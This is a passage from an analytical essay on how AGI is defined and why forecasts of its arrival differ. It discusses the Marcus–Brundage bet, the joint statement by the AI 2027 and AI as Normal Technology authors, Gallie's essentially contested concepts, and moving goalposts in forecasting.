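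Brundage wins if AI can do eight of these ten tasks by the end of 2027, so he needs at least two of the last four. They left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, because they didn't want the result to depend on robotics. They allow some tailoring of a system to a task, but not ten completely separate systems. They suggest a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work per task as a guide to reasonable cost.

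If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. If he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of his. At those odds the bet favours Brundage only if his chance of winning is above

20,000 / (20,000 + 2,000) = 91%.

Early in 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* took a very different view, giving Brundage a 17% chance of winning. Charity bets are an imperfect guide to what people believe, but Marcus and Brundage say the odds of their bet reflect Brundage's strong confidence. The forecasters had read the same list of tasks, so their disagreement with Brundage can't be mainly about the definition of AGI.

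The forecasters' doubts seem to have been about the hardest tasks and the deadline. On related questions, Metaculus users gave a 99% chance that AI could answer questions about a new novel before 2030, and a 90% chance that it could convert mathematical proofs.

Even this list doesn't end arguments about words. Under the terms, a panel of judges with broad discretion decides what counts as "Nobel-caliber". Marcus and Brundage also don't say what success on seven tasks would show about generality. One reader commented that the prize-winning tasks go well beyond what he would expect of AGI, so he could think, without contradiction, both that Marcus will win the bet and that AGI will exist by then.

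### Where two opposing camps agree

The scenario *AI 2027* and Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* both appeared in April 2025 and became the standard examples of opposite views about the future of AI. That November, Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who helped write *AI 2027*, published a joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor in Asterisk, titled *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It grew out of a two-day workshop where participants from both sides looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

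The statement starts from an agreed definition of "strong AGI": AI systems that learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate with each other at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply.

| Question | What both sides accept | What they still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | AI could match or beat experts on most existing ones by 2027 or 2028 | How far high scores fall short of usefulness at work |
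| Everyday tasks | AI may still be unreliable at booking a flight at the end of 2029 | Whether people will fix such faults within about ten years or need much longer |
| AI research | Automating part of it will speed up progress, but not dramatically | Whether automating all of it would cause a rapid rise in ability |
| The economy | AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Whether something far more disruptive will soon follow |
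| Strong AGI | It probably won't arrive before 2029 | Whether it is likely within a decade |

The two sides also agree on many policies. They say AI should not control critical systems, because nobody has solved the problem of making it behave as people intend. They want developers to be more open, independent auditors to evaluate systems, and governments to build enough expertise to follow what companies are doing. Both would consider a secret, rapid rise in AI capabilities dangerous.

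But they still forecast very different dates after agreeing on a definition. Kokotajlo's median for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years, which rules out strong AGI until about 2075, 40 years after Lifland's median.

Chalmers's test is to ban the disputed term, here "strong AGI", and see whether the disagreement remains. We can ask instead whether, in 2045, there will be many jobs in which people outperform the best AI. Narayanan and Kapoor say yes, while Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland think the answer is more likely to be no. Narayanan and Kapoor may have understood the shared definition differently, since they think any kind of AGI is a joint property of a system and its environment, but the question about jobs doesn't depend on that definition. The second premise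 of the argument is therefore false, at least for some of the best-known people in the debate.

The forecasts behind *AI 2027* also moved without any announced change of definition. At publication, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and the other two authors gave 2031. By November, all three dates were two to four years later, because of events since publication and improvements to the forecasting model. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that the authors later judged progress to have run at about two thirds of the scenario's pace. At that pace, progress expected to take two and a half years would take three and three quarters, moving a date in late 2027 to early 2029.

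### What the remaining dispute is about

Most of the remaining disagreement is about how fast AI research will speed up, how well success on tests carries over to work, and how quickly people will adopt AI, which are questions about the world rather than about definitions.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors expect progress in research to accelerate sharply once AI can do all of it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect constraints such as a shortage of real-world data to hold progress back, though they admit that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does begin to improve itself in this way. METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled is evidence of an acceleration, but it does little to show which side is right, since both expected partial automation to help somewhat. Narayanan and Kapoor would find it much harder to explain successive doublings, with people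 doing less of the work each time.

The dispute about tests is similar. Both sides expected high scores, including on ARC-AGI-3, so Astra's results on it could not decide between them. They disagree about how much can be inferred from such scores about work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* illustrates how much can depend on the tasks. It forecasts that by the end of 2026 AI will succeed half the time on software tasks that would take people years or even decades, provided that the results are easy to check and the work needs few new ideas. For 90% reliability on the same kind of task, the forecast falls to hours or days. Readers will expect very different things of the decade depending on which figure they generalise from.

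Narayanan and Kapoor think developers can build strong AGI only by repeatedly deploying systems in the real world and learning from their failures. If they are right, adoption matters even to people who define AGI by capability, because slow adoption delays the capability itself as well as its effects. Observer's article claims that even if AI progress stopped today, businesses and labour markets would need more than a decade to absorb the AI they already have. That delay would matter much less to developers if they could get enough experience from simulations or a few early customers.

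People can forecast adoption without mentioning AGI. *zeshen's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, instead sets limits on economic change. It predicts, for example, that the richest 1% will receive less than 35% of income and that the earnings advantage of American graduates will not fall below 30%. People can check these forecasts without deciding whether a machine is intelligent, although the measures are open to objection because taxes and trade also affect them.

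### Arguing about what the word should mean

The argument about the word can still be worthwhile when there is also a factual dispute. In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie described what he called essentially contested concepts, such as art and democracy. People who understand these concepts keep disagreeing about how to apply them, partly because calling something art or a democracy also praises it. More evidence about a painting or a government may not settle the disagreement.

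Aguilera Briones finds that "intelligence" meets several of Gallie's conditions for an essentially contested concept. It is a term of praise, it has many components, people revise it in light of new cases, and rival users know that others dispute their use of it. He leaves open whether it meets another condition, that the rivals all recognise a common exemplar. The obvious candidate is an ordinary human adult. Most people in the debate treat such an adult as their model of general intelligence, but they disagree about whether her knowledge, her ability to learn or her place in a profession makes her one. Gopnik is an exception, since she denies that general intelligence exists even in people.

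Gallie's idea explains why a better benchmark is unlikely to end the argument over who may call a system AGI, but it doesn't explain the 40-year gap in the joint statement, because people can eventually find out whether AI outperforms humans in many jobs.

The philosophers David Plunkett and Tim Sundell think people often use a word to argue about what it should mean, without saying so. They call this a metalinguistic negotiation. Suppose one person says a racehorse is an athlete and another says it isn't. The two may agree about the horse's speed, training and muscles. They could be arguing about whether to extend to horses a word that carries admiration, and perhaps a right to certain prizes. By Chalmers's test the dispute is about a word, but the parties may have good reason to care who wins.

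Chalmers accepts that some verbal disputes matter. Whether an act counts as murder or torture has serious consequences, as does whether somebody has fulfilled a contract. Less depends directly on the word "AGI" now that OpenAI and Microsoft have dropped it from their agreement, but the word still affects what investors, lawmakers and the public expect. When Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era and Marcus objected, they were partly arguing over who could use a prestigious label.

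When people are negotiating what "AGI" should mean, there is no correct date for its arrival. The definition they choose does not change when any system will exist, but they can have practical reasons for choosing it. An economist planning for unemployment has a reason to reserve the term for systems that can replace workers, while a laboratory worried about losing control of its models may want it to apply earlier.

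### A drive to the Bay Area

People argue about the meaning of AGI more now than when it seemed remote. In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving used a comparison to argue that this doesn't show the concept was incoherent all along. Someone driving to the San Francisco Bay Area has a clear enough destination while she is far away, and only has to decide where in the Bay Area she is going as she arrives.

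Suppose two passengers in a car have different destination towns in mind, 80 kilometres apart. When the car is 2,000 kilometres away, the difference is 4% of the journey and hardly worth discussing. With 160 kilometres left, it is half the remaining journey, so the disagreement matters more even though neither passenger has changed their mind.

Some disagreements about AGI are disagreements about words. At the faster doubling rate, the time horizon takes about six months to grow from one year to three years. Six months was under 2% of the wait for someone who expected AGI in 30 years, but it is about a fifth of the wait for someone who expects a one-year horizon in 28 months.

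Other definitions were never close together. In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, researchers expected to wait 38 years for machines that could do every task and 142 years for machines that could do every occupation. Two people who use "AGI" for these different milestones could agree about the course of AI progress for decades and still give dates about a century apart, so it would help to settle which milestone each one means before comparing their timelines.

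Irving is right that growing disagreement doesn't prove incoherence. A concept is incoherent if its requirements conflict, so that nothing could meet them all. Disagreement about whether AGI has arrived may show only that the word was vague, or that it had several meanings, each coherent. How much the vagueness matters depends on how far apart in time AI systems would satisfy the different meanings.

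Growing disagreement about what AGI means also does not show that AGI is near. People argue about the definition when they think AGI is close, but they may be wrong. They also had to spell out what they meant because machines had beaten champions at chess and Go and passed versions of the Turing test without seeming generally intelligent. And because the term attracts money, people would argue about it however far away AGI was.

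### When the goalposts move

Each success of this kind leads to the complaint that sceptics are moving the goalposts. According to Scientific American, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people redefine "real intelligence" whenever a machine meets the old definition, and dismiss the skill it has mastered as mechanical to keep humanity special. Chess lost much of its importance in discussions of intelligence after Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, and GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test received very little news coverage.

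Revising a definition of intelligence after a machine meets it can be a reasonable response to evidence. Many people thought that a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well. Deep Blue played chess superbly but could do nothing else, so they learned that chess didn't require general intelligence. It would have been silly to insist that Deep Blue was generally intelligent because it had passed an old test.

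Sceptics often claim both that machines won't do a certain thing for a long time and that doing it would require general intelligence. When a machine does it early, a sceptic may reasonably revise their definition of intelligence and give up the second claim, but the revision is evasive if it hides that the first claim was wrong. Someone who said in 2020 that no machine would write a competent essay before 2050 made a bad forecast, whether or not writing essays requires intelligence.

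A fair revision also needs a reason other than the machine's success. Critics could point to everything Deep Blue couldn't do. A sceptic who says only that a test "can't have been hard enough" is rejecting the evidence by assuming that machines lack intelligence. It helps if she names the next test in advance and says what she would conclude if a machine passed it.

Marcus has done better on this than his reputation among AI enthusiasts might suggest. *Mantic Monday* (2022) lists five tasks he proposed that year for a bet with Musk, and four of them, about films, novels, code and proofs, reappear in his bet with Brundage. Dropping the fifth, cooking, made things easier for AI, but the later bet requires eight tasks out of ten instead of three out of five, and adds Pulitzers, Oscars and Nobels. An AI that could handle only films, novels and proofs would have won the earlier bet but not the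 later one. Brundage accepted this higher bar before anyone knew the result. Later clarifications were also public, and one made the mathematical task easier by limiting the background material that a proof could depend on.

People can also loosen the definition of AGI to make it easier to meet. Quattrociocchi and colleagues complain that some people have done this by equating AGI with benchmark scores or economically useful work, while companies' commercial interest in announcing it has grown. Those who loosen the definition should be held to the same standard as sceptics who tighten it. A company that promised a system able to do almost any job, then announced AGI when its model passed some exams, would be protecting a failed prediction just as a stubborn sceptic does.

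Some forecasters keep the test and change their forecast. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that, of 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 could solve 14 at least some of the time but only four reliably. *Hurtling through 2026* grades earlier predictions against criteria fixed beforehand. AI had clearly met the criterion for solving the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, but not the one for making an excellent ten-hour text adventure from a one-paragraph prompt.

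A forecast without a definition cannot be graded this way. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, examines the *State of AI Report 2026* by the investor Nathan Benaich, who publishes predictions every autumn and grades them a year later. Of his previous ten, he counted two as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. He sensibly requires a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them. The last of his nine new predictions, "AGI 2027", has no conditions, so when he grades it next autumn he will have to choose the standard after seeing the result.
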